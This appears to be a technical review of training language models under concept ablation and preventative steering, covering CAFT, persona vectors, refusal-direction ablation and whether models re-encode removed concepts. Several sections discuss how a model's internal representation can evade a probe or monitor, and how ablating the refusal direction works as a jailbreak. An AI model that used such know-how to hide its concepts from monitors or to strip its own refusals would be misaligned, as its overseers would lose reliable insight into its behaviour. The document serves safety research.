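The reading along v can also change as a side effect, because the same weights usually affect many directions. Suppose a single weight θ sets both coordinates, with h1 = 2 − 0.5θ and h2 = θ. At θ = 0 the activation is (2, 0), as before. Under ablation, the task gradient raises θ until h2 reaches 2, which lowers h1 to 1. This halves the probe's score, even though the loss never depended on h1. If the coefficient of θ in h1 were +0.5, the score would have risen to 3.

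The same thing can happen with the one frozen matrix. Its weights along v stay fixed, but its inputs come from other weights that keep training, so the product of its weights and inputs can change.

The optimizer can also move the reading along v. The proof concerns the gradient, which plain gradient descent follows exactly, but Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales the gradient separately for each weight. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (4, −3), the gradient's component along v is 0.6 · 4 − 0.8 · 3 = 0. Adam's first step still lowers the first coordinate and raises the second by about the same amount η, which shifts the reading by about −0.6η + 0.8η = 0.2η. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also gradually lowers the reading when no gradient maintains it.

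All of these changes are representation drift. A comparison run without the intervention is less useful for identifying drift under ablation than under a penalty, because ablation itself changes what the model learns from the task gradient.

### Writing the ablation into the weights

Keeping the edit at deployment requires no extra computation if the developer builds it into the weights. If a matrix W adds its output to the residual stream, replacing W with W − vvᵀW removes the component along v from W's output. Doing this for every such matrix has the same effect as ablating v at every layer.

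But the proof doesn't apply to later training of the edited model. Nothing projects the gradient any more, so a training step can put the missing component back. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens. They removed or weakened the refusal direction in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 0.90 to 0.06. Then they fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data. Supervised training on a general dataset, in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals, brought the refusal rate back to 0.61. Reinforcement learning with a different dataset left it at 0.07, perhaps because its training signal favoured refusals much less often.

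Across all runs, which included a second edit for shorter answers, fine-tuning restored only about 0.4% of the strength that the weights had lost along the direction. The small changes along it bore little resemblance to the original weights, with an average cosine of 0.071. Refusal therefore returned mostly through other changes to the weights, although fine-tuning could have restored what the edit removed.

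This result weakens any argument that the blocked gradient alone will keep a behaviour away, because a large change in behaviour may need hardly any change along the direction that once controlled it. The low figure doesn't show that training avoided v in particular, since a short fine-tune changes all weights only slightly.

### Zero as the reference point

Ablation can set the reading along v to any fixed number c instead of zero:

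h′ = h − ⟨h, v⟩v + cv

Adding a constant c does not affect the gradient, so the proof still holds. Mean ablation sets c to the average reading over some set of texts, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also considers constants found by optimization. The proof requires the developer to treat c as fixed. If the training code recomputes the average from the current batch and lets gradients flow through it, every activation in the batch influences c, and the gradient along v is no longer zero.

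The choice of the constant c changes what the model has to learn. In the two-coordinate model, h2 settles at 2 − c. After the developer lifts the edit, the output is h1 + 2 − c, which misses the target by h1 − c. Starting from (2, 0), the output is 4 when c = 0, 3 when c = 1, and the correct 2 when c = 2. But with c = 2 the edit changes nothing for this input, so h2 stays at 0 and the output still depends entirely on the concept. In a real model the reading varies between inputs, and mean ablation removes that variation but keeps the average contribution.

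Marshall and colleagues argue that an activation of zero usually doesn't mean a concept is absent. Typical activations lie far from the origin, and the typical level of most behaviours in a model is not "none". In their tests on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, ablating the refusal direction to zero produced strings of digits and word fragments, while setting it to its average over prompts the model answers without refusing produced coherent text.

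Other experiments differ on which constant does less damage. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero too aggressive a replacement for the outputs of whole components in language models, because zeros can push later layers into states that did not occur in training. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image networks, ablating to zero hurt performance significantly less than ablating to the mean. A plausible reason is that many units in these networks are often at zero. If so, the damage depends on how typical the chosen value is for the layer, which a developer can check before training starts.

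### The two effects of concept ablation fine-tuning

In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), the developer ablates chosen directions during fine-tuning to get the model to learn the task without relying on them, then runs the finished model without the edit. One application is preventing emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. To find the directions, the developer can fine-tune once without the edit, compare the activations before and after, and take the directions along which they differ most. CAFT then ablates several directions at once, and the proof applies to all of them.

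*Persona Vectors* (2025, appendix J.1) raised a doubt about why CAFT works. It suggested that the original model's readings for "evil" and "sycophancy" were negative, so setting them to zero pushed the activations toward those traits. For example, if the average reading is −3, ablation to zero adds an average of 3 along v. CAFT would then act like preventative steering. A commenter in an online discussion agreed and pointed out that the residual stream has no preferred origin.

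Helena Casademunt, who developed CAFT with colleagues, replied that zero was an arbitrary choice, because fixing the chosen directions at any constant stops them from influencing the output and blocks the gradient through them. She accepted that the constant could still matter, because it changes the model's behaviour during training and therefore what the model has to learn. CAFT thus affects both the activations and the gradients, and she described experiments that separate the two effects.

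In the detached version, the forward pass subtracts the projection onto v as usual, but the backward pass treats the subtracted vector as a constant. The later layers receive activations with no component along v, while the earlier weights receive the full gradient, including its component along v. The gradient-only version leaves the activations alone and removes the component along v from the gradient.

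The two-coordinate model shows how differently these can end. All four runs here start at (0, 0), before the model uses the concept:

| Training | Later layers see h1? | h1 receives gradient? | Final activation | Output without any edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | yes | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Full ablation | no | no | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Detached | no | yes | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Gradient-only | yes | no | (0, 2) | 2 |

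In the detached run, the error pushes up both coordinates, but the subtraction cancels every increase in h1. The error therefore lasts until h2 alone reaches 2, and by then h1 has also reached 2. The model learns the concept while the edit keeps it from affecting the output, and the concept takes effect once the developer removes the edit. Gradient-only training looks as good as full ablation here only because the output weights are fixed at 1 and h1 starts at zero. In a real network, the later layers could learn to rely more on a reading that is already there.

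Casademunt ran both versions on two models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Mistral family, and later added a test with constant steering vectors. In the following table, model A is the one on which the detached version worked:

| Intervention during fine-tuning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| CAFT | reduced misalignment | reduced misalignment |
| Detached version | slightly weaker than CAFT | no reduction, similar to ordinary fine-tuning |
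| Gradient-only version | did not work | recovered most of CAFT's effect |
| Steering vector that worked | the average projection, subtracted | the average projection, added |

On model B, the results match the arithmetic of the small model. Removing the concept from the forward pass had no effect as long as the gradient could still train the earlier weights along the concept's direction, and blocking the gradient produced most of the effect. On model A, blocking the gradient seems to have mattered little, and changing the activations produced most of the effect.

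The commenter had predicted that ablation to zero would steer model A toward misalignment, and model B away from it or at right angles to it. Casademunt tested this by steering with a constant vector that subtracts the average projection. Ablation subtracts the projection, so this vector imitates its effect on the activations. This worked on model A. On model B the opposite vector worked, which suggests that ablation there steers away from misalignment and leaves the model with more of it to learn. On both models she had to scale the average projection up by about three to five times to get close to the full effect. If CAFT on model A were only a constant push, a factor of one should have been enough. The detached version subtracts a different amount at each token, which may account for some of the difference.

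Casademunt's tentative explanation for the gradient-only results was that a model with unedited activations has two ways around a blocked gradient. Its later layers can learn to read more from the blocked directions, or it can use other misaligned directions. She suspected that model B had no other misaligned directions easy enough to learn, so learning only the narrow task was easier than becoming broadly misaligned. She was unsure why one effect dominated in each model, and two models are too few to settle it.

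The distinction matters less for the pressure to hide than for CAFT's success. None of these variants puts a probe's score in the loss, so none exerts direct pressure, even where the gradient along v stays open. Blocking the gradient also prevents ordinary task training from strengthening the concept along the ablated direction, but this protection depends on knowing in advance which directions fine-tuning would change. Casademunt thought that the emergent misalignment case might favour preventative steering, because thinking about misalignment may be so helpful for the task that it is hard to suppress. She thought ablation was better suited to spurious correlations, where the model should ignore a feature whichever way it points, provided the developer finds nearly all the directions that carry it.

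## What steering does to the gradient

Ablation blocks the gradient along v because the loss no longer depends on the reading there. Steering keeps that dependence. The later layers receive h′ = h + αv, and because αv is a constant, any change in h changes h′ by the same amount. The chain rule then gives

gradient on h = ∇L(h + αv)

which is the ordinary task gradient at a point shifted by αv. Training can still raise or lower the reading along v, and the strength α affects which of the two happens.

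In the two-coordinate model, v is (1, 0), so the steered output is h1 + h2 + α and both coordinates have the gradient h1 + h2 + α − 2. Training moves each coordinate against its gradient, so the first push on each from (0, 0) is 2 − α:

| α | First push on each coordinate | Loss at the start | Final activation | Output once steering stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
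| 2 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −1 |

At α = 2, the vector alone brings the output to the target, so there is no error and training changes nothing. At α = 3, the steered output overshoots the target by 1. Training lowers both coordinates until the steered output returns to the target of 2, and the probe's reading ends at −0.5, below where it started. Strong steering can therefore lower a probe's reading even when the loss includes no detector.

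In this model, training can hide the concept only by moving signal from coordinate 1 to coordinate 2. A score penalty causes this by making the gradient on coordinate 1 larger than the gradient on coordinate 2 by λ. Steering adds the same α to both gradients, so the difference h1 − h2 never changes and training favors neither coordinate.

For a small α, the steered gradient is roughly ∇L(h) + αHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. In the two-coordinate model, every entry of H is 1, so steering changes the gradient equally in both coordinates. In a real network, Hv may have a large component along v and a small one along another direction that could carry the same concept. Steering would then reduce learning along v but do little to prevent the network from learning the concept along the other direction.

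The later layers can also adapt. With α = 3, the initial error is 1 and the inputs are 3 and 0, so the gradient is 1 · 3 = 3 for the weight on coordinate 1 and zero for the weight on coordinate 2. If these weights can train, the later layers become less sensitive to the concept direction. This couldn't happen under ablation because the input along v was zero.

Steering also acts on a concept that the model already uses. If training starts from (2, 0), the first push on each coordinate is −α, and training ends at (2 − α/2, −α/2). Once steering stops, the output is 2 − α, the same as when training starts from (0, 0). But the probe's reading depends on the starting point. With α = 2, the model ends at (1, −1), where the second coordinate cancels the first, so the output is zero, but the probe still reads 1.

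### Preventative steering and explaining away

Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* for fine-tuning on data that contain an unwanted trait, such as flattery. The method adds a vector for the trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning. This vector is the average activation over answers that show the trait minus the average over answers that don't. If adding it already makes the model flatter the user, the weights have less flattery to learn from the data.

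The usual name for this idea is "explaining away". Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, gave it a mathematical form. They start from a standard result about training that maximizes a reward while penalizing departures from the original model. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible model is

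π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

They then treat the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept. Some terms are intended, such as helpfulness, and others merely correlate with the reward. Suppose the unwanted concept's term raises the log-probability of an answer by U, and the steering vector already raises it by S. With the vector in place, training has to add only U − S, which remains when the developer removes the vector. If S equals U, the model learns none of the concept. If S is larger, the model ends up with less of the concept than it had before training, as in the two-coordinate model at α = 3.

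Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the training prompts to add a trait, such as overconfidence or a habit of talking about goblins. Steering during training substantially reduced the traits. So did subtracting a detector's score from the reward, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the trait and drops it after training.

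Their framework treats all of these as one operation, including the detector score in the reward. That is reasonable for predicting the ideal model's answers, but it can't show whether a model hides anything, because the formula contains prompts and answers but no activations. A probe can give entirely different readings on two models with identical answer probabilities. The framework also assumes concepts are independent. In experiments on formatting, suppressing one habit, such as using tables, often changed others, such as using bold text, and Bhalla and colleagues attribute their main failures to such overlap.

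### Measuring the push along an "evil" vector

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the gradient under preventative steering. Like the Bhalla paper, it comes partly from Goodfire, and McGrath co-wrote both, so neither is an independent test of the company's programme.

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 4,681 conversations in which the assistant gives malicious advice. In one example, the user asks about openness to other perspectives and the assistant explains how to gaslight and isolate someone. During training, they added the "evil" vector after layer 20 of 28, at every token, with α = 2. The vector did not have length one, so this α is not comparable with the small model's. Another language model then scored 200 answers from each trained model on how evil they were, from 0 to 100.

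They compared steering with inoculation prompting, which added one of three prompts, chosen at random, to each example. To choose fair strengths for the two defences, they also trained on a version of the data written entirely in capital letters, reasoning that a good defence should block the malice but let the model learn the harmless style. Without a defence, 99.4% of the letters in the trained model's answers were capitals. At the chosen strengths, this fell to 50.8% with steering and 54.8% with prompts. Stronger settings blocked nearly all of the malice but also most of the capitals. The two-coordinate model has the same weakness, because the vector removes the error that coordinate 2 would have learned from.

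An earlier version of the paper used a strength of 1.5 and five prompts, so its figures differ from the main results below.

| | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after training | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Cosine of the push with the "evil" vector, before training | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
| Loss on the training answers, before training | 3.703 | 3.968 | 3.358 |
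| Reading along the vector after training, relative to the original model | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |

The second row shows the average direction, over tokens, in which a training step would move the activation if it could change the activation directly. A positive cosine means a push toward the trait. Without steering, the data pushed the model toward evil, and adding the vector reversed the push. The prompts brought the push close to zero.

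The cosines are small, so only a little of the gradient lies along the vector. A reversal alone does not show that steering works as a defence, because a random vector of the same length also produced a push against itself. The term αHv predicts this wherever the loss curves upward along the added vector. But the data had not been pushing the model along that random direction, and the model trained with the random vector still had 98% of the undefended model's evil score.

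The reversed push faded as the model adapted to the vector. Over the first 100 conversations, the cosine went from −0.0226 to −0.0040. When Grant and colleagues measured the same weights without the vector, the push toward evil had grown from 0.0122 to 0.0308 over training. In the small model, the push on each coordinate without steering also grows, from 2 at the start to 3 at (−0.5, −0.5). A developer who removes the vector and keeps training on the same data should therefore expect the trait to return, perhaps faster than the original model would have learned it.

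Steering also reduced a trait the model had already learned. Grant and colleagues took a model with an evil score of 91.7 and trained it again on the same data. The score ended 61.0 points lower with steering than with ordinary retraining, but only 0.7 points lower with the three prompts. At every steering strength they tried on both models, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the increase that the same strength had prevented in a fresh model. This agrees with the formula 2 − α for the final output, which is the same whether training starts from (0, 0) or (2, 0).

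### Why the loss can rise

Adding the vector at the steering strength used in the main runs raised the loss on the data from 3.703 to 3.968, whereas inoculation prompts lowered it. If steering worked only by making the trait in the data less surprising, it should have lowered the loss too. The loss was below its unsteered value only up to α = 1, with a minimum at α = 0.75, but the defence kept improving at higher strengths. The evil score fell from 63.3 at α = 1 to 33.3 at α = 2 and 2.8 at α = 9.

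The loss and the push are linked by the chain rule. Because the same vector enters at every token t,

dL/dα = Σₜ ⟨∇L at token t, v⟩

The loss is therefore lowest at the strength where the total push along v changes from positive to negative. In the two-coordinate model that is α = 2, where the loss is zero. The relation held in all 44 curves that Grant and colleagues checked, which covered different vectors, datasets and prompts. Beyond the minimum, the vector adds more of the concept than fitting the data requires, which is the case S > U. So a rising loss is compatible with a broad version of explaining away, but not with the simple version in which the vector just helps the model predict the data.

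The small model learns nothing at the strength where the push is zero, because it has only one error and the vector can cancel it completely. This doesn't hold in the real model, where the push along the "evil" vector had already reversed at α = 1 but the evil score still climbed from 0 to 63.3. A malicious answer differs from a harmless one in many ways, and one vector can't account for all of them. The model must have learned much of the trait through something other than a push along v.

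### Forcing the gradient or removing it

Grant and colleagues tested this by changing the gradient directly. At every token and every layer's output, they took the gradient's component along the "evil" vector and either made it push the reading down, made it push the reading up, or removed it. These runs lasted one pass through the data instead of three, so their scores are not comparable with those above.

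| Component along the "evil" vector | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 23.6 | 1.2 |
| Forced down | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Forced up | 96.1 | 91.5 | 90.7 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 43.2 | 1.1 |

The direction of the push matters. Forcing activations up along the evil direction made the model evil even on harmless data, where its evil score rose from 0 to 97.7, though its answers also became much less coherent. The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect on an undefended model.

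Removing the component also had almost no effect. The model reached 90.0 with the component removed, compared with 89.6 undefended, even though no gradient could push along the "evil" vector at any layer. The gradient-only version of CAFT does something similar to the backward pass, and it failed on one of Casademunt's two models, perhaps for the same reason: the model can still learn the trait through other directions and the later layers.

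Under steering, removing the component raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2. The undefended model scored 46 points higher with the same removal, so around 70% of the defence remained. The reversed push along v therefore explains only part of how steering works. The rest presumably comes from the vector's effect on the gradient in other directions. Grant and colleagues calculated that at most about 8% of the change in the gradient, measured by squared length, lies along v.

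The runs with the component forced down closely resemble a score penalty on a probe that reads v at every layer, except that the strength varies with the task gradient instead of being fixed at λ. After one pass through the data, the behaviour had almost disappeared, and coherence had fallen only from 89.4 to 81.8. Pushing directly against a concept direction therefore does not always produce hiding, at least in a short run where the push acts on all layers at once. This fits the earlier toy network, in which penalties at several layers left fewer ways to evade them.

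When training ran longer, for three passes, the forced push drove the average reading along the vector from −22.8 to −859.8, and the model wrote strings of unconnected words. Ordinary steering at α = 2 settled at −30.2. Steering stops moving the activations once they have compensated for the vector, because the error that drives them disappears, whereas the forced push continues whatever the activations are. However, models trained with steering at extreme strengths (α = 100 or more) also became incoherent.

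### Failed defences and side effects

Grant and colleagues repeated the gradient measurement for sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, pirate speech and writing in capitals, and for the "evil" trait on three more models. Steering produced a push against the trait in all nine combinations of trait and model, but the size of the change in the gradient was a poor indicator of how strong the defence was. For hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B, the change was larger than for the "evil" trait, yet the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering lowered the evil score from 90.9 to 55.8, while a single inoculation prompt lowered it to 0.9.

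Some steering failures had a recognizable cause. On Qwen3-4B, the data already pushed against the hallucination vector without steering, so steering had no push toward the trait to reverse, and the score fell only from 99.2 to 98.5. The same model refused nearly every request to play an evil assistant, and none of its answers counted as evil. The first "evil" vector computed from it therefore separated refusals from ordinary answers, and steering with it gave no protection. A vector computed from another model's evil answers lowered the score from 90.4 to 42.2.

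A vector for the wrong trait can also be unsuitable. At α = 5, a sycophancy vector lowered the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4, while an "evil" vector lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2. The gradient of the untrained model predicted both results, so measuring it is a useful low-compute check before training. The check isn't reliable enough to replace the training run, because steering also blocked a seventh trait, answering in Spanish, at a strength where the average push along its vector had hardly changed.

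Steering may also have unintended effects on behaviour. Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also preserved refusals. They steered three models against sycophancy and hallucination at strengths from 0 to 3, and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

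With the hallucination vector, compliance on one set of harmful requests, HarmBench, fell sharply:

| Model | Compliance, no steering | Compliance, α = 3 | Hallucination score, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Most of this change had happened by α = 1.25, where the models still hallucinated in more than 96% of cases. The vector thus affected refusals more than hallucination. One reason is that training on the hallucination data had weakened refusals, and steering may have prevented some of that damage.

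The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with the unsafe prompts in another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%, while HarmBench results did not change. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, so monitoring it would not have revealed either effect. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and give no confidence intervals, so the small shifts are hard to interpret. The drops of 39 to 85 points with the hallucination vector are much too large to dismiss as noise.

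### Hiding or removal?

The lower reading after preventative steering could mean that the trait is hidden or that less of it is present. The evil score also fell, from 91.7 without a defence to 33.3 with steering, which suggests that training kept much of the trait out of the model.

Steering is also less likely than a penalty to produce pure hiding. When a penalty shifts the activations, the later layers learn to compensate, so the behaviour survives. Steering trains the later layers with the vector present, so when the developer removes it, nothing compensates for the downward shift that training produced, and the output falls with the reading. In the two-coordinate model at α = 3, the reading ends at −0.5 and the output at −1.

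A comparison with the original model is less reassuring. The original had an evil score of 0. The steered model scored 33.3, with about 30% of its answers at 50 or more, yet its average reading along the "evil" vector was 7.0 lower than the original's. The model trained with inoculation prompts had almost the same evil score as the steered model, but its reading was 2.2 higher than the original's. A monitor that kept the original threshold along this vector would therefore rate the steered model as less evil than the original, which never gave an evil answer in the tests.

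This nearly meets the definition of hiding, since the score fell while the concept drove a substantial part of the behaviour. But the score fell because training counteracted a vector that was too strong for the data, not because a detector rewarded the fall. A probe that reads the same direction picks up this change. How much a different probe's score falls depends on its angle to the vector. If the whole shift lay along v, a probe with a cosine of 0.25 to v would show a drop of about 1.75 instead of 7.0.

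There are two possible explanations for the evil that remains after steering. The model may represent it along directions other than v, which is plausible because the undefended model learned the trait almost fully with no gradient along v. Or steering may have lowered the reading on all text by a similar amount, in which case evil answers would still score higher than harmless ones and a new threshold would repair the monitor. Grant and colleagues took their readings on the evil training conversations rather than on the trained models' own answers, and compared the "evil" vector only with a sycophancy vector and a random direction. They did not fit a new probe to the steered model, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

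The behavioural evidence is also limited, because how much of the trait remained after steering depended heavily on the context. When Grant and colleagues replaced the system prompt used in training with the model's default one, the steered model's evil score dropped from 33.3 to 4.8, while the undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. A developer who tested only with the default prompt would have concluded that steering had removed nearly all of the trait.

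## When training needs the removed concept

Training under ablation does not reward a low probe score, but it does reward anything that recovers the task performance lost to the edit. The model could recover it by re-encoding the concept along directions that the edit does not touch. The concept would then influence the output again, and a probe that reads only the ablated direction would miss it. The benefit of re-encoding depends on how much the task needs the concept and on what else could replace it.

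### The most that re-encoding can save

Let L_now be the task loss under the edit at some point in training, and let L_with be the lowest loss the network could reach under the edit if it re-encoded the concept. Re-encoding can then save at most L_now − L_with. Let L_without be the lowest loss the network could reach without the concept. Once training has reached that loss, the most that re-encoding can still save is

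L_without − L_with

which is zero if a harmless solution fits the data as well as the concept does.

Ablating coordinate 1 at (2, 0) in the two-coordinate model leaves a loss of 2, which either re-encoding or a harmless solution could remove. Once a harmless feature has raised coordinate 2 to a value of 2, re-encoding can't reduce the loss any further. If the harmless feature could raise coordinate 2 only to 1.5, a loss of ½ · 0.5² = 0.125 would remain, which re-encoding could remove.

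Under a score penalty, hiding the concept lowers the loss by λ times the fall in the score, however little the task depends on the concept. With λ = 0.1, reducing a reading from 2 to 0 lowers the loss by 0.2, even if coordinate 1 affects the output only on inputs that never occur in training. If the ETH group had ablated a harmfulness direction instead of penalizing a probe, re-encoding would have lowered the loss only to the extent that the benign exchanges depended on the removed information. But the harmful behaviour might also have returned as soon as the edit ended, since nothing in the training data would have made the model unlearn it.

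A developer can roughly estimate how much undoing the edit would lower the loss by measuring the loss with and without the edit before training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that ablating the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B cut the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01, but raised the average loss on The Pile, a large text collection, only from 2.348 to 2.362. Undoing the edit would therefore lower the loss on such text by just 0.014.

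This estimate can be too low because it covers only the model's current uses of the concept. At (0, 0) in the small model, ablation leaves the loss at 2, although re-encoding the concept could later reduce it to 0. An average can also hide strong pressure from a few examples. Suppose one answer in a thousand is a refusal, and the edit raises the loss on that answer by 10. The average rises by only 0.01 per answer, but the refusals all push the model in the same direction, and the rest of the data may barely counteract them. In the experiments of Glass and colleagues, about this share of refusals was enough to restore much of the behaviour.

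### A harmless replacement or the same concept

As with the penalty, suppose coordinate 2 combines a harmless solution x and the re-encoded concept y, so the output under ablation is 2x + y. Training again ends with the harmless solution supplying 80% of the output. The loss is also zero for complete removal (x = 1, y = 0) and complete re-encoding (x = 0, y = 2). The gradient is zero at all of these points, so training stays at whichever one it reaches.

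The factors 2 and 1 measure how far a given change in the weights moves the output. If we call them a and b, the harmless share of the output is a²/(a² + b²). The factors are squared because a larger factor makes a route's weights change faster and also makes each unit of change move the output further.

| Ease of the harmless route, a | Ease of re-encoding, b | Harmless share of the output |
|---|---|---|
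| 2 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0% |

When a model already relies on a concept, ablation is therefore no better than a penalty at directing training toward a harmless replacement. Its advantage is that it stops creating pressure to find a replacement once the model has what it needs to do the task.

How easily a real network re-encodes a removed concept depends partly on what it already represents elsewhere. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers pruned the neurons associated with people's names from DistilBERT, a small language model, and then retrained it. After eight epochs, the concept had spread more evenly over the middle and later layers. Most neurons had taken on meanings close to their old ones, which suggests that retraining built on what the model already represented.

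The original training data can also affect how much of a concept a single edit removes. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found that, in a one-billion-parameter model, training on refusals with repetitive openings concentrated the gradients, and with them the refusal features, in a few dimensions. More varied openings could spread both out and make refusal harder to ablate, so an edit along one direction would leave more of the concept for training to strengthen.

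### How robust an edit has to be

Nanda argues that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance, so if the task has an acceptable solution, an edit only has to be harder to break than that solution is to learn. In the formula, this means b has to be small relative to a. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, re-encoding supplies only about 1% of the replacement. Nanda, who worked on CAFT, regards it as a case where this seems to work to some extent.

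Goodfire gives similar advice in its principle of not "fighting backprop." In its example, a developer trains a model on mathematics written in pirate speech but wants it to learn only the mathematics. Projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails because fitting the training text still requires pirate speech. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath called backpropagating through a probe the straightforward example of fighting gradient descent. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, distinguished between blocking an update and reshaping the loss landscape so that the gradient no longer points toward the unwanted representation.

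Whether ablation works against backpropagation depends on the data. If fitting the data requires the concept, ablation blocks one route and training finds another. If a harmless feature fits the data equally well, ablation makes the unwanted route useless, and training can reduce the loss through the harmless feature alone. This may be why Goodfire's essay lists CAFT among its inspirations but rejects projecting gradients. The essay also claims that the company has ways of modifying gradient flow that training has not yet circumvented. Balsam described some of the related work as unpublished, so the claim is weak evidence until others can test it.

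If no acceptable solution exists, then a = 0, and re-encoding eventually supplies the whole output. Making re-encoding harder, by lowering b, only delays this. With a step size of 0.25, the error halves about every 2.4 steps when b = 1 and about every 277 steps when b = 0.1. A short training run could therefore make an edit look durable when it has only slowed re-encoding. When every answer in the training data was malicious, Grant and colleagues' undefended model learned malice almost fully with no gradient along the "evil" vector.

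A developer in this position has to change what training requires of the weights. One option is to add data that an acceptable solution fits better. Another is preventative steering, which supplies the concept from outside the weights. Steering helps only if the finished model can do without the concept.

McGrath's example of theory of mind, a model's grasp of what the user thinks and wants, is a harder case. A model needs it to follow instructions and almost certainly to flatter. He thinks removing it completely would make the model really bad, so an intervention should only stop the model from using it for flattery. If a developer ablated theory of mind during ordinary assistant training, training on the instructions in the data would reward the model for rebuilding it, and the model could then use the new copy for flattery too.

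### Compensation that was there before training

Some behaviour survives ablation without re-encoding, because later components immediately make up for part of the loss. Work on this self-repair, including the hydra effect, left open whether these components switch on in response to the damage. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that they were already active before the ablation.

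Suppose a later component in the small model subtracts a quarter of h1 from the output. At (2, 0) it subtracts 0.5, so the output is 1.5. Ablating coordinate 1 removes both its contribution of 2 and the subtraction, so the output falls by 1.5. Someone who expected a fall of 2 would conclude that another component had added 0.5 to compensate, when the ablation had only stopped the existing subtraction.

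Ahmad and colleagues tested their explanation on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to their value on the opposite statement, and measured how the contributions of 81 later components changed.

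The components' contributions changed roughly linearly with the signal's strength. A component that switches on after damage would instead contribute the same amount until the signal became weak, and only then contribute more. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and 52 of these counteracted the neurons they responded to. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two intermediate settings fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Slopes tended to be steeper where a component's input weights matched the neurons' output more closely, which researchers can check without ablating anything.

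These results come from one task, measured at one token, and from components chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. They don't rule out components elsewhere that do become active. With either kind of self-repair, a developer should still measure behaviour right after the edit, before any training. Any behaviour that survives at that point comes from weights the model already had, so only a later recovery can be learned re-encoding.

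The same study gives another reason to be careful about ablating to zero. If a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, its neutral value is 2, so setting it to zero pushes every statement toward "false". Training then has to correct this bias as well as make up for the lost information.

### Refusal trained to survive ablation

The most direct evidence that training can replace an ablated concept comes from a study that tried to make this happen. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) taught models to refuse harmful requests with the refusal direction ablated, because many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer such requests) work by suppressing that direction.

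They fine-tuned three models on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and a similar number of harmless requests paired with helpful answers. On a random share of the harmful requests they ablated the refusal direction, which they recomputed every four steps because training might move it. The finished models ran without the edit. To test them, Yu and colleagues ablated the direction again and measured how often the models gave harmful answers:

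| Model | Before training | After refusal training without the edit | After refusal training under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

On Llama-3-8B, almost all of the improvement came from training under ablation, but on Gemma-7B, about two-thirds of the improvement also appeared when the model trained on the same data without ablation. The first column shows that before training, Llama-3-8B with its refusal direction ablated already gave no harmful answer to nearly half of the requests.

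The models may have re-encoded the same concept or learned to recognize harmful requests by other features. Some remaining failures suggest that the replacement was incomplete. Certain attack prompts still worked on the trained Llama-3-8B when they led it to answer in Italian or slang, which differ greatly from the instructions Yu and colleagues used to compute the refusal direction.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) left the models fewer ways to reuse old directions. They found a direction that controlled refusal, ablated it at every layer and token on harmful prompts, and trained the model to refuse anyway. They did this for ten rounds, each time finding a new direction and ablating it along with all the earlier ones. Ablating all ten directions in the finished Llama-3-8B raised its rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%.

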